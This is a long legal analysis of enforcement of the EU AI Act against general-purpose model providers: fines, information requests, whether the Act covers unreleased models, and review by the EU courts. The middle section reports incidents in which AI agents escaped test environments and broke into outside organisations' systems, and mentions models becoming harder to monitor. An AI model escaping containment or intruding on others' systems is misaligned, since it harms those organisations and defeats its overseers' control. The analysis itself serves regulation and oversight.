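3. Three months was an undue delay. The Code, which the Commission found adequate and Brenta signed, allows five days.
4. Brenta knew about the theft in March and had no good reason to wait.
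5. Brenta therefore negligently infringed Article 55.

The decision has a proper legal basis as written, but it would be defective if its last step said that Brenta had infringed the Code's Measure 9.3. Its finding depends on the second step, where the Commission's reading goes furthest beyond the Act's definition. If the EU courts rejected that reading, the finding would lose its basis.

The decision would bind only Brenta. Halden would still read it closely, since the Commission would need a good reason to treat a similar theft at Halden differently.

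The Commission doesn't have to show that a provider infringed Article 55 before fining it for silence or for refusing access. If Brenta thinks that theft is not a reportable incident, it can say so in its answer to a request for information. Refusing to answer for that reason would be a serious risk, because the Commission may need the facts to decide whether the duty to report applied.

### A fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover

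The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

Suppose Brenta has a turnover of €20 billion, and the Commission finds that it negligently used outdated tools to evaluate a new model. In setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the amount proportionate. It does not appear to have published a method for calculating a fine from these factors, so every percentage below except the first is invented.

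| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximum: 3% of €20 billion | €600 million |
| Starting amount for the nature and gravity of the infringement: 0.5% of turnover | €100 million |
| Increase of 20% for duration | €120 million |
| Reduction of 25% for commitments under the Code | €90 million |

On these figures, the Code saves Brenta €30 million. Under Article 101, the Commission "shall" take into account commitments made in a code of practice, which is firmer than the "may" in the guidelines. But the Act does not guarantee a reduction. The Commission could even use the Code against Brenta by arguing that a company that had promised state-of-the-art evaluations knew what careful testing involved.

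The Code could help Brenta more by preventing a fine than by reducing one. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. If Brenta had followed precise measures that the Commission had assessed as adequate, it would have a good argument that it was not negligent.

If Halden had the same turnover and made the same mistake, it could not claim the last reduction. It could still argue that its own safeguards made the infringement less grave, and the Commission would have to consider that argument under the ordinary criteria.

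The same €600 million maximum would apply if Brenta gave a misleading answer to a request for information. EU competition law limits fines for that kind of offence to 1% of turnover, compared with 10% for a cartel. Under the AI Act, only the requirement that fines be proportionate keeps the fine for a misleading answer lower than the fine for a dangerous model.

Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which are daily or weekly sums that build up until a company complies, but it does not specify when the Commission may impose them or how large they may be. The procedural rules set time limits for these payments but do not supply the missing details, so the Commission would have difficulty charging Brenta a daily penalty.

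Before it fines Brenta, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, plus annexes. Brenta can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, while named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

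### The first requests

These procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, two weeks before the first requests went out. The AI Office had said it would keep using informal dialogues first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the formal powers as an option if those dialogues are not enough.

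The August requests fit that description. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked providers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

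The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. The requests therefore went largely to companies the AI Office knew too little about, and receiving one did not in itself mean that the Commission suspected a model was dangerous.

The questions show how the AI Office uses the Code. The Office asked about access for outside evaluators, whom the Code normally requires but the Act does not. Mätzler concludes that the Office expects providers to have documentation ready, to have a representative in place, and either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. As Mätzler words it, this last expectation goes slightly further than the Act, which requires companies that have not signed to comply with Articles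 53 and 55.

### From August to December

The Commission's tone hardened in September as more incidents involving AI agents became public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also said that incident reports were not a formality and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. Providers can take this as a hint about what the AI Office considers "relevant information" in a report under Article 55, but a remark at a press briefing is not binding.

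According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Dublin speech and describes the remarks to the panel.

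Virkkunen did not name any companies in Dublin, but dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as saying that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it found these insufficient.

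In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to the news site Rapporteur, which Uuk cites. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could support a finding that a company failed to assess or mitigate a systemic risk, not only that it reported an incident late.

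*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and that, according to Bloomberg, it could open formal proceedings that month. By then the Commission did not appear to have ordered a measure or fined anyone under these powers. Opening proceedings would not mean it had found an infringement, and it would first have to address the companies' argument that the Act does not cover models still in testing.

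### How many people do this work

Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people at the end of July. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter had backed a plan for 100.

The Commission can also get help from outside. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced in June that the Commission had appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The procedural rules let it assign panel members to an evaluation without a public call. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints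 from companies that build on someone else's model.

In November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the Commission's stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for more capacity to verify what providers say about themselves. That capacity would support the use of the stronger powers, because a company that contests a fine will look for weaknesses in the Commission's checks. A small team can send 30 letters in a week, but it needs much longer to test whether the answers are true.

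## Does the Act reach a model that escapes before release?

The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that the companies were still testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models. The answer depends on a few phrases in the Act about research and about placing a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines and the Code cover more of a model's life than those phrases seem to allow.

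### What the companies disclosed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. At the end of that month, Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three outside organisations. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google reported on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

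OpenAI staff described the incident at a security conference on 5 August. Zhang Ying (2026) points out in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that the company published its official report on 26 August, more than a month after the first disclosure. A company that gives the AI Office documents voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, can cooperate without accepting that Article 55 required it to report anything.

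It is unclear when OpenAI knew enough to report. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the company's monitoring missed the behaviour, which an unrelated outage revealed about two months later. Zhang cites safety experts who found that staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. If the reporting duty applied, the Commission would need to settle when OpenAI knew, because a delay counts against a company only from that point.

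### The case against jurisdiction

The argument that the Act does not apply rests on three provisions and one fact:

1. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service.
2. Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before that point out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.
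3. Under Articles 2(1) and 3(3), the duties fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market.
4. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet placed the models on the EU market when the incidents happened.

Any one of the three provisions would be enough to defeat the Commission's case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He added that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. Küsters also concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, and Zhang calls the combined effect of the definitions a structural gap.

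The EU legislature tied the Act's duties to placing a model on the market, although it could have expressly covered unreleased models. California did so in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

The argument depends on its factual premise, which the Commission can check separately for each model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's report as saying that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. That suggests other models had smaller roles. If one of them was already on sale in the EU, the exclusions would not cover it.

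### The Commission's lifecycle argument

Under Recital 114 of the Act, providers of models with systemic risk should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". In paragraphs 22 to 24 of its guidelines, the European Commission starts that lifecycle at the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. The lifecycle includes everything the provider then does to develop the model, before or after release. The Commission concludes that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously from the start of the large pre-training run.

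This explains when a covered model's lifecycle begins. It doesn't show that a model is covered if its developer never places it on the market, and the guidelines could not remove an exclusion that Parliament and the Council enacted.

The Commission has better support in the Act's articles. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be months before the model is placed on the market. The word "provider" must therefore sometimes include a company that intends to release a model but has not yet done so.

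Scannell's side can answer that early notification only helps the AI Office prepare for a release. Recital 112 supports this, since it says the information helps the Office anticipate the placing of such models on the market. But recital 114 also calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market. If nothing before release mattered under the Act, a provider could skip those evaluations without consequence.

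One way to reconcile these provisions is to say that a company has no duties under Chapter V while it keeps a research model in the laboratory, but that if it places the model on the market, it must be able to show that it assessed the risks arising during development. Recital 97 supports this reading. It excludes research models from the definition, "without prejudice" to the obligation to comply once a company places a model on the market after such research. This reading gives effect to each provision, but it would not cover a model whose developer never releases it.

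### Does an escape bring the Act into play?

An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a different argument. Bot Mutiny quotes the official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". According to the official, however, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

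The argument fits the probable purpose of Article 2(8). The legislature could exempt research because a contained experiment does little harm to outsiders, and that reason no longer applies when the model breaks into someone else's servers. One could also argue that the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers was not a "testing activity", even though it began during a test.

The Act's wording is a stronger obstacle to applying it to an escaped model. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not require a test to stay contained. It does require companies to follow other EU law in their research, so data protection rules, for example, would still apply. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply a model to Hugging Face by failing to contain it. Article 2(1) lists the connections to the EU that bring a company under the Act, and an unplanned effect on the market is not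 one of them. EU competition law, by contrast, can apply to conduct abroad because of its effects in the EU.

If the Act begins to apply only when the model escapes, it does not cover the company's earlier design of the test environment. The Commission could then fault the company for how it reported the escape or dealt with the consequences, but not easily for containing the model badly. The comparison with a virus has the same weakness, because governments regulate laboratories before a virus escapes.

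The research exclusion has one express limit, which is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) gives this limit a simple reading, under which a research model loses its special status and must comply with the Act once someone tests it in the real world.

A model's escape does not clearly fit the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article about AI in healthcare, adds that these tests involve human participants and prior approval from the authorities. It also points out that the Act does not define "real-world conditions" in general. The escaped agent was outside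 the simulation, but nobody planned its escape, and breaking into Hugging Face was not its intended purpose.

A company that deliberately connected an agent to the live internet to test it on real websites would come closer to the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions. Even if the test met that definition, and so fell outside the exclusion in Article 2(8), the Commission would still have to show that the model was a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63) and that the company was its provider.

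### Five versions of one escape

Suppose Brenta, the hypothetical developer, is testing an agent in May when it escapes and enters the systems of a hospital supplier in Lyon. Whether the Act applies to the underlying model depends on what Brenta does with that model.

| Brenta's situation | Text that decides | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| It releases the model in the EU in September | Article 55, on risks from development | The Act applies, at the latest from release |
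| It never releases the model or puts it to use | Articles 2(1) and 3(3), on who is a provider | The Act does not apply |
| It uses the model only inside the company | Recital 97, on a company's own systems | Open, with a good case for the Commission if staff in the EU use it |
| It is testing a new version of a model already on sale | Paragraph 23 of the guidelines, on what counts as one model | The Act applies, if a court accepts that the versions are one model |
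| It has signed the Code | The Safety and Security chapter | Brenta has promised to manage risks during development, but the promise creates no legal duty |

Brenta trains the model further between May and September, then releases it under a new name. On the Commission's reading, it is still the model that escaped. Brenta must assess the systemic risks of the model it releases, and the escape is strong evidence of a possible loss of control. The AI Office could ask what Brenta learned from the escape and what it changed.

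It is harder to determine when Brenta must report the escape. If the duties begin at release but cover earlier events, Brenta need not report it before September. The Commission could argue that the duty arose in May, because the model's lifecycle had already begun. A fine for not reporting in May would depend on that broad reading. If Brenta still had not reported the escape in October, the Commission would have a much stronger case, provided the escape met the definition of a serious incident.

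If Brenta deletes the model after the escape, the company has not supplied it to anyone. Brenta may have notified the Commission when training began, but that notification was for a release that never happened. This result is awkward because the company could take its most troublesome model outside the Act by not releasing it, and the AI Office might never learn of the escape.

Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents in testing, perhaps through the Code or guidance on Article 55. That would help with models being prepared for the market. The Commission could also use guidance to invite reports about models that never reach the market, but making those reports compulsory would probably require an amendment to the Act.

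**Internal use.** Developers often use their models internally before they sell them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Suppose Brenta's engineers use the new model every day to write code, and Brenta has no plan to release it.

Article 2(1) covers AI *systems* that a company puts into service, which includes supplying them for its own use in the EU. For general-purpose *models*, it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo argues from recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent will usually be such a system, since an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, according to a European Commission FAQ. On this argument, the duties begin when the company's engineers start using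 the agent.

Pistillo also argues that without this reading the Act would be inconsistent, because it would cover internal systems that run on weaker, specialised models but not the most capable internal models. Pistillo further argues that "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity" could include use in the provider's own business, but concedes that this strains the natural meaning of placing something on the market. It would also leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting a system into service.

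The recital is the better basis, but it cannot extend the Act beyond Article 2(1). Where the agent is used also matters. Brenta is using it in the EU if its engineers in Paris use it, but the connection to the EU is much weaker if only its staff in California do, even if the agent later breaks into a server in Lyon. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in the EU use the agent's output, though the provision on output concerns systems and does not mention models.

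The Commission's guidelines also have a narrower rule for internal use that is essential to a service for others. That rule might also cover Brenta's coding agent if the agent maintains the software behind Brenta's chatbot. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission can cite that sentence against a developer of a very powerful internal model. The developer can reply that the obligations are not "relevant" until the model meets the definition of a general-purpose model.

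Brenta might instead rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models specifically developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets "scientific" by borrowing a distinction from the EU's chemicals law between small-scale experiments under controlled conditions and research aimed at a product. The exclusion would probably cover a model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception, but not an agent that helps to build Brenta's next commercial model.

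The comparison with chemicals is only a starting point, because scientific research can be enormous, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and can produce methods that a company later uses in a product. But if a court adopted the test of controlled conditions, a model's escape would be evidence against a company's claim to have met it.

The Commission's case is strongest for a new version of a model already on the market. If Brenta fine-tunes a model it already sells to make a new version, the guidelines treat the work as further development of the same model. Article 2(8) excludes activity before a model is placed on the market, and on this reading Brenta's model is already there. Brenta therefore has to manage the new version's risks even while it is available only to testers.

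Brenta could object that the Act does not define where one model ends and the next begins. A version with much greater capabilities, sold under a different name, might seem like a new model to its users. The guidelines do not bind Brenta, so it could make that argument in court. But if Brenta has kept a single set of documentation for all versions because the guidelines let it treat them as one model, its claim after an escape that they are separate models would be weak.

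If Brenta starts a new large pre-training run, a new lifecycle begins under the guidelines, and the sale of an older model no longer settles whether the Act applies to the new one. The Act could therefore apply clearly to one escaped agent but only doubtfully to another that escaped from the same test on the same day. One of the most useful facts to establish about OpenAI's internal research model is whether it came from the same pre-training run as a model the company sold.

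Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise in recital (a) of the Safety and Security chapter that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before release. Measure 1.2 applies this to continuous risk assessment, and Measure 4.2 bars them from continuing to develop a model whose risks are unacceptable. Pistillo points out that the chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk. Developers may use that ability long before release.

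If Brenta has signed, it can hardly argue that the AI Office has no legitimate interest in what happens during development. It can still argue that it made these promises to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, so they extend no further than Article 55 does. That argument is fairly weak for a model that Brenta plans to market, because the chapter expressly covers the period before release. It is stronger for a model that Brenta never meant to sell.

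### What the Commission can do next

The European Commission may be able to act on an escape without establishing that the Act covers the escaped model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in the EU and clearly have duties under the Act for those models. The Commission accepts in its guidelines that a provider may develop some risk measures once and apply them to all its models. If a company used the same containment and monitoring for its released models as for the one that escaped, the escape would be evidence that it had not properly managed the risks of the released models.

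The Commission would still need to show how the weakness affected a released model, because a flaw in one test environment might not affect a chatbot that runs elsewhere. But an investigation on this basis would avoid the three provisions that protect research, and the AI Office could ask for the relevant records whatever the status of the escaped model.

Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission is considering a broader theory that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory is hard to reconcile with the anonymous official's statement that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. It makes more sense if the Commission relies on the lifecycle argument, or if the companies used the models for something besides research.

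The incidents became public in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began. A finding that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate in August would therefore be legally safer than one based only on events earlier in the summer.

Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has confirmed the Commission also sent binding requests to several Chinese companies. If the anonymous official's theory is right, what OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about effects in the EU could help decide whether the Act applies. Those effects matter less under the lifecycle argument, which holds that a provider has to assess systemic risks before anyone is harmed.

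Stanciuc says the formal proceedings that the Commission may open in December could slip to January. The public case for applying the Act to an escaped model still consists largely of general guidelines and an anonymous official's remarks. Neither gives a company a precise assurance that the Commission will not intervene in its testing.

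## How the Court of Justice can confirm or overturn a reading

The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the AI Act means. Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union requires the Court to ensure that the law is observed when anyone interprets or applies the treaties, and its authority extends to legislation such as the AI Act. The Commission can publish and enforce its own reading of Article 55 of the Act, but it has to abandon that reading if the Court rejects it. If the Commission fines a developer over a model that escaped during testing, in what Euronews called the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, the Court will have final authority over whether the Act covered that model.

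The institution contains two courts. Companies start in the General Court and can appeal, on points of law only, to the higher court, which is itself called the Court of Justice. Neither can take up a question on its own initiative. Somebody has to bring a case, by one of four routes in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union:

| Article | How a reading reaches the judges | What they can do |
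|---|---|---|
| 263 | A company or government asks them to annul a binding EU act | Annul the act, wholly or in part |
| 267 | A national court sends a question during a lawsuit | Interpret EU law, or declare an EU act invalid |
| 277 | A party challenging one act argues that a general act behind it is unlawful | Disregard the general act in that case |
| 261 | A company contests the amount of a fine | Cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

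### Challenging a Commission decision

Suppose the Commission fines Brenta, the invented developer, for waiting three months to report the theft of a model's parameters. Brenta has two months and ten days from receiving the decision to ask the General Court to annul it. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its powers.

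Its best argument is that theft alone is not a serious incident. If the judges agree, they annul the fine, and the Commission can no longer rely on that part of its guidelines against anyone. If they annul the decision only because the Commission explained it badly, the Commission can adopt a new one with the same reading and better reasons.

Article 277 also lets Brenta challenge the rules on which a decision is based. The Commission's procedural rules of 2026 allow interim measures that the Act does not mention. If the Commission used such a measure to keep Brenta's model off the market, Brenta could argue that the rules go beyond the Act, even if the deadline for challenging them directly had passed. If Brenta won, the rules would remain in force, but the Commission could not use them to justify that decision.

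Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which Article 261 of the treaty permits. The judges can replace the Commission's amount with their own, including a higher one, which carries some risk for Brenta. But they can only annul or uphold an order to change or withdraw a model.

A company normally has to wait for a final decision before it can sue. Opening formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, as the Commission may soon do, would be a preparatory step, so neither company could expect a court to annul it. But a company can sometimes challenge an earlier step if that step already binds someone. In a case about WhatsApp, the European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy authorities, issued a binding decision requiring the Irish authority to change its planned measures, including the fines. The Irish authority then fined WhatsApp a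 total of €225 million. The General Court dismissed WhatsApp's action against the Board's decision as premature, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held in February that WhatsApp could challenge that decision directly.

If a developer risks a fine by not answering one of the AI Office's "simple requests" of August 2026, the request is binding, and the developer should be able to ask the General Court to annul it. The Commission could reply that a simple request is not binding, but it would then have trouble fining a developer for not answering.

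### Why the guidelines are hard to attack directly

Article 263 excludes recommendations and opinions from review, and the Court applies the same rule to any other text without binding legal effects. In *Belgium v Commission*, its 2018 judgment on a Commission recommendation about gambling, the Court described recommending as "a power to exhort and to persuade", separate from the power to bind. It allowed an exception for a text that is not a genuine recommendation. Judges decide whether the exception applies by looking at the text's content, its context and the powers of the institution that adopted it.

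Belgium could not meet that test. Most of the recommendation used non-mandatory language, and it expressly left governments free to regulate gambling. The Dutch and German versions used more imperative language, but this did not help Belgium because all language versions have equal value and none can override the others.

Meta also failed in its case against a European Data Protection Board opinion on "consent or pay", the practice of letting users choose between tracking and a fee. In *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the General Court held that the opinion was not open to challenge and dismissed Meta's claim for damages. Meta had pointed to the opinion's use of words such as "should" and "should not", but the judges read them as calling for in-depth consideration, according to the passage Barczentewicz quotes in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change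 in the GDPR*. Barczentewicz, a critic of the Board, objects that such guidance is non-binding in theory but easily becomes the law in action. Meta appealed in July 2025, as MLex reported in *Meta's appeal over 'consent or pay' rejection published by top EU Court* (2025).

France successfully challenged a Commission communication on pension funds. In 1991 the Commission had proposed a directive on how freely these funds could invest. The governments in the Council could not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it on 6 December 1994. Eleven days later the Commission published a communication with almost the same content, which it described as a mere interpretation of the treaty. The Court annulled the communication in March 1997. Its press release, *Communication on an internal market for pension funds annulled* (1997), gives two main reasons. The wording was imperative, and the treaty's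 general ban on unjustified restrictions did not already contain the communication's detailed rules. The Commission had therefore tried to create new obligations, which only the Council could do. France had brought a similar case a few years earlier, *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), against a communication that was supposed to explain a directive but added duties for governments.

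The Commission's AI guidelines look much more like the gambling recommendation than the pension communication, because the Commission worded them as non-binding and the Act required it to write them. France's argument would be strongest against the footnote that adds the one-third threshold to the conditions for notifying the Commission.

A developer would face two more obstacles that France did not. A company generally has to show that a text not addressed to it concerns it directly and, in most cases, individually, whereas governments can bring these actions without showing that an act affects them in particular. The Commission also published the guidelines in July 2025, and the deadline for challenging them directly passed that autumn. A new version with new obligations would start a new period for challenges, but only to what had changed.

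### Through a national court

The French Banking Federation found a way around these obstacles. In 2016 the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers. The French banking supervisor announced in September 2017 that it complied with them. The federation asked France's highest administrative court to annul the announcement, arguing that the agency had no power to issue the guidelines.

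In *Fédération bancaire française v Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution* (2021), the Court of Justice held that nobody could bring an annulment action against the European Banking Authority's guidelines because they were not binding. The law told supervisors and banks to "make every effort" to comply, but supervisors could refuse if they gave reasons, and banks could at most be required to report whether they complied. The French court could still ask the Court of Justice whether the guidelines were valid, because Article 267 covers all acts of the EU institutions. The federation did not have to show that the guidelines concerned it individually, as long as the dispute was genuine.

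The Court then checked strictly whether the agency had stayed within its powers. It did so even though the guidelines were not binding, because they could still lead supervisors to press banks to change their practices. The Court upheld the guidelines. A commentary on the judgment, *Case C-911/19 Fédération Bancaire Française*, finds the reasoning rather ambiguous, because a text without binding effects would normally escape judicial review.

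The ruling also strengthens the case for giving the AI guidelines some weight in national courts. The Court extended to guidelines its *Grimaldi* rule that national judges must take recommendations into consideration. However, the law on the banking agency gives the agency's guidelines the same status as recommendations, and the AI Act does not do this for the Commission's guidelines.

A developer would need a different kind of lawsuit from the federation's, such as a contract dispute, because no national supervisor applies Chapter V and there is no national announcement to challenge. Suppose Halden, the invented company that modifies another developer's model, sells the modified model to a Spanish insurer under a contract that requires Halden to comply with the AI Act. The insurer refuses to pay because Halden has written none of the documentation a provider must have. Halden answers that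 it is not a provider. The Spanish judge has to decide who is right and can ask the Court of Justice what "provider" means.

Halden could not insist on a referral to the Court of Justice. A lower court can choose whether to refer a question, but a court of last resort must do so unless the answer is already clear. The judge also chooses the wording of the question. A question about what the Act means would probably be more useful to Halden than one about whether the guidelines are valid. A national judge cannot declare an EU act invalid, but can decline to follow the guidelines because they aren't binding.

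If the Court were asked whether the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are valid, it might find few grounds to strike them down, even under strict review. Article 96 does not name these models among its topics for guidelines, but the words "in particular" introduce the list, so the Commission can also write about other parts of the Act. A challenge to a single passage that created a new duty would have better prospects than a challenge to the guidelines as a whole.

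### A correct rule in the wrong kind of act

In September 2025 Meta and TikTok won cases in the General Court over the supervisory fees they were charged under the Digital Services Act, although the court found nothing wrong with their duty to pay. The Act requires very large online platforms to pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them, which depends on each service's average monthly users in the EU. In November 2023 the Commission issued decisions setting the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It counted their users with a common method, based on data from outside companies, and attached the method to each decision.

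The General Court ruled for Meta and TikTok and annulled the decisions. Its press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act. But to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly, the court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, so the two companies did not get their money back.

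The Commission appealed in both cases, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates the appeal against Meta to 20 November 2025. The Court of Justice could still reverse the judgments, and the 12 months do not begin while the appeals are pending.

The AI Act has a similar weak point. Article 53(5) empowers the Commission to adopt delegated acts that set out how to measure and calculate what providers must document, including training compute. The Commission has instead used an annex to its guidelines to explain how to count compute. Suppose it decides that Brenta's model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but only when counting the compute used to generate synthetic data that Brenta later discarded. Brenta could argue that the counting method decided the outcome, as it did in Meta's case, and that it belonged in a delegated act.

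The Commission would have two decent answers. The first is that Article 53(5) is about documentation, not about which models have systemic risk. The second is that the Act itself defines the threshold by the cumulative compute used for training, so the Commission could defend its count as an interpretation of those words, which the judges can check. This second answer works only if the Commission explains in its decision why the discarded data counts under the Act, rather than merely citing the annex.

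### Questions of law and technical judgements

The Court decides what the law means without deferring to the Commission. When it reviews the Commission's complex technical or economic assessments, it checks whether the Commission followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons, got the facts right and avoided a manifest error, but it does not replace the Commission's judgement with its own.

A dispute over Brenta's evaluation methods would involve both questions of law and technical assessments. The judges would decide for themselves whether "state of the art" includes a testing tool that exists in only one laboratory, because that is a question of law. Whether Brenta's tools were so far behind that its results were unreliable is a technical assessment. Likewise, the judges would decide for themselves whether Article 52 allows the Commission to demand evidence "manifestly" calling a model's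 status into question, but they would be reluctant to second-guess the Commission's reading of benchmark scores.

In *Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice held that even under the lighter review, judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusions. The case concerned a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The General Court had annulled the Commission's ban on the merger after such a review, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment.

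An older case about a microscope may be even more relevant to the AI Office. A university in Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. Relying on a group of experts, the Commission refused because it believed a European company made an equivalent. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court found the refusal invalid because the experts lacked the specialist knowledge they needed, the university had had no chance to put its case to them, and the Commission had not explained its reasons properly. Judges who know little about testing AI models could likewise check whether anyone who worked on the decision had evaluated such a model before, and whether the Commission addressed Brenta's main objections.

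Because the Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law, Brenta has to win most of its technical arguments in the General Court. But the dispute over escaped models is almost entirely about what the Act means, so it could be appealed to the Court of Justice.

### The one-third rule in court

Suppose Halden trains the other developer's model further with 40% of the original compute, and the Commission fines it for failing to write a provider's documentation. If Halden sues, the judges would have to decide whether it is a provider. They would start from the Act and interpret it, like any EU law, by its wording, context and purpose.

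The definition of a provider in Article 3 uses the verb "develop", which covers turning an existing model into a new one, but it doesn't specify how different the new model has to be or mention compute. The judges could compare the other language versions, though these are unlikely to contain a fraction of compute that the English lacks.

The context supports both sides. Recitals 97 and 109 both deal with modified models, so the legislature expected some modifiers to be providers. Halden could point to the rules on high-risk AI systems, under which a company becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term by the effect on the system's compliance or intended purpose, not by the effort that went into the modification. Halden could add that Parliament and the Council wrote a compute figure into Article 51 when they wanted one, but none for modifications.

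The purpose of the duties probably matters most. A provider documents its model so that others know what it can do. If Halden has changed the model so much that the original documentation no longer describes it, only Halden can write documentation that does. Using 40% of the original compute makes such a change likely but not certain. Halden might have used most of that compute to train the model on medical records and ended up with one that scores almost the same as before on every test.

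The Court would therefore probably accept the one-third rule as a useful indication, but not as decisive. The Commission could well lose if it had relied on the 40% alone, but should win if it had also shown that the model had gained new capabilities. Halden's best evidence would be test results from before and after the modification, which it would need to have kept.

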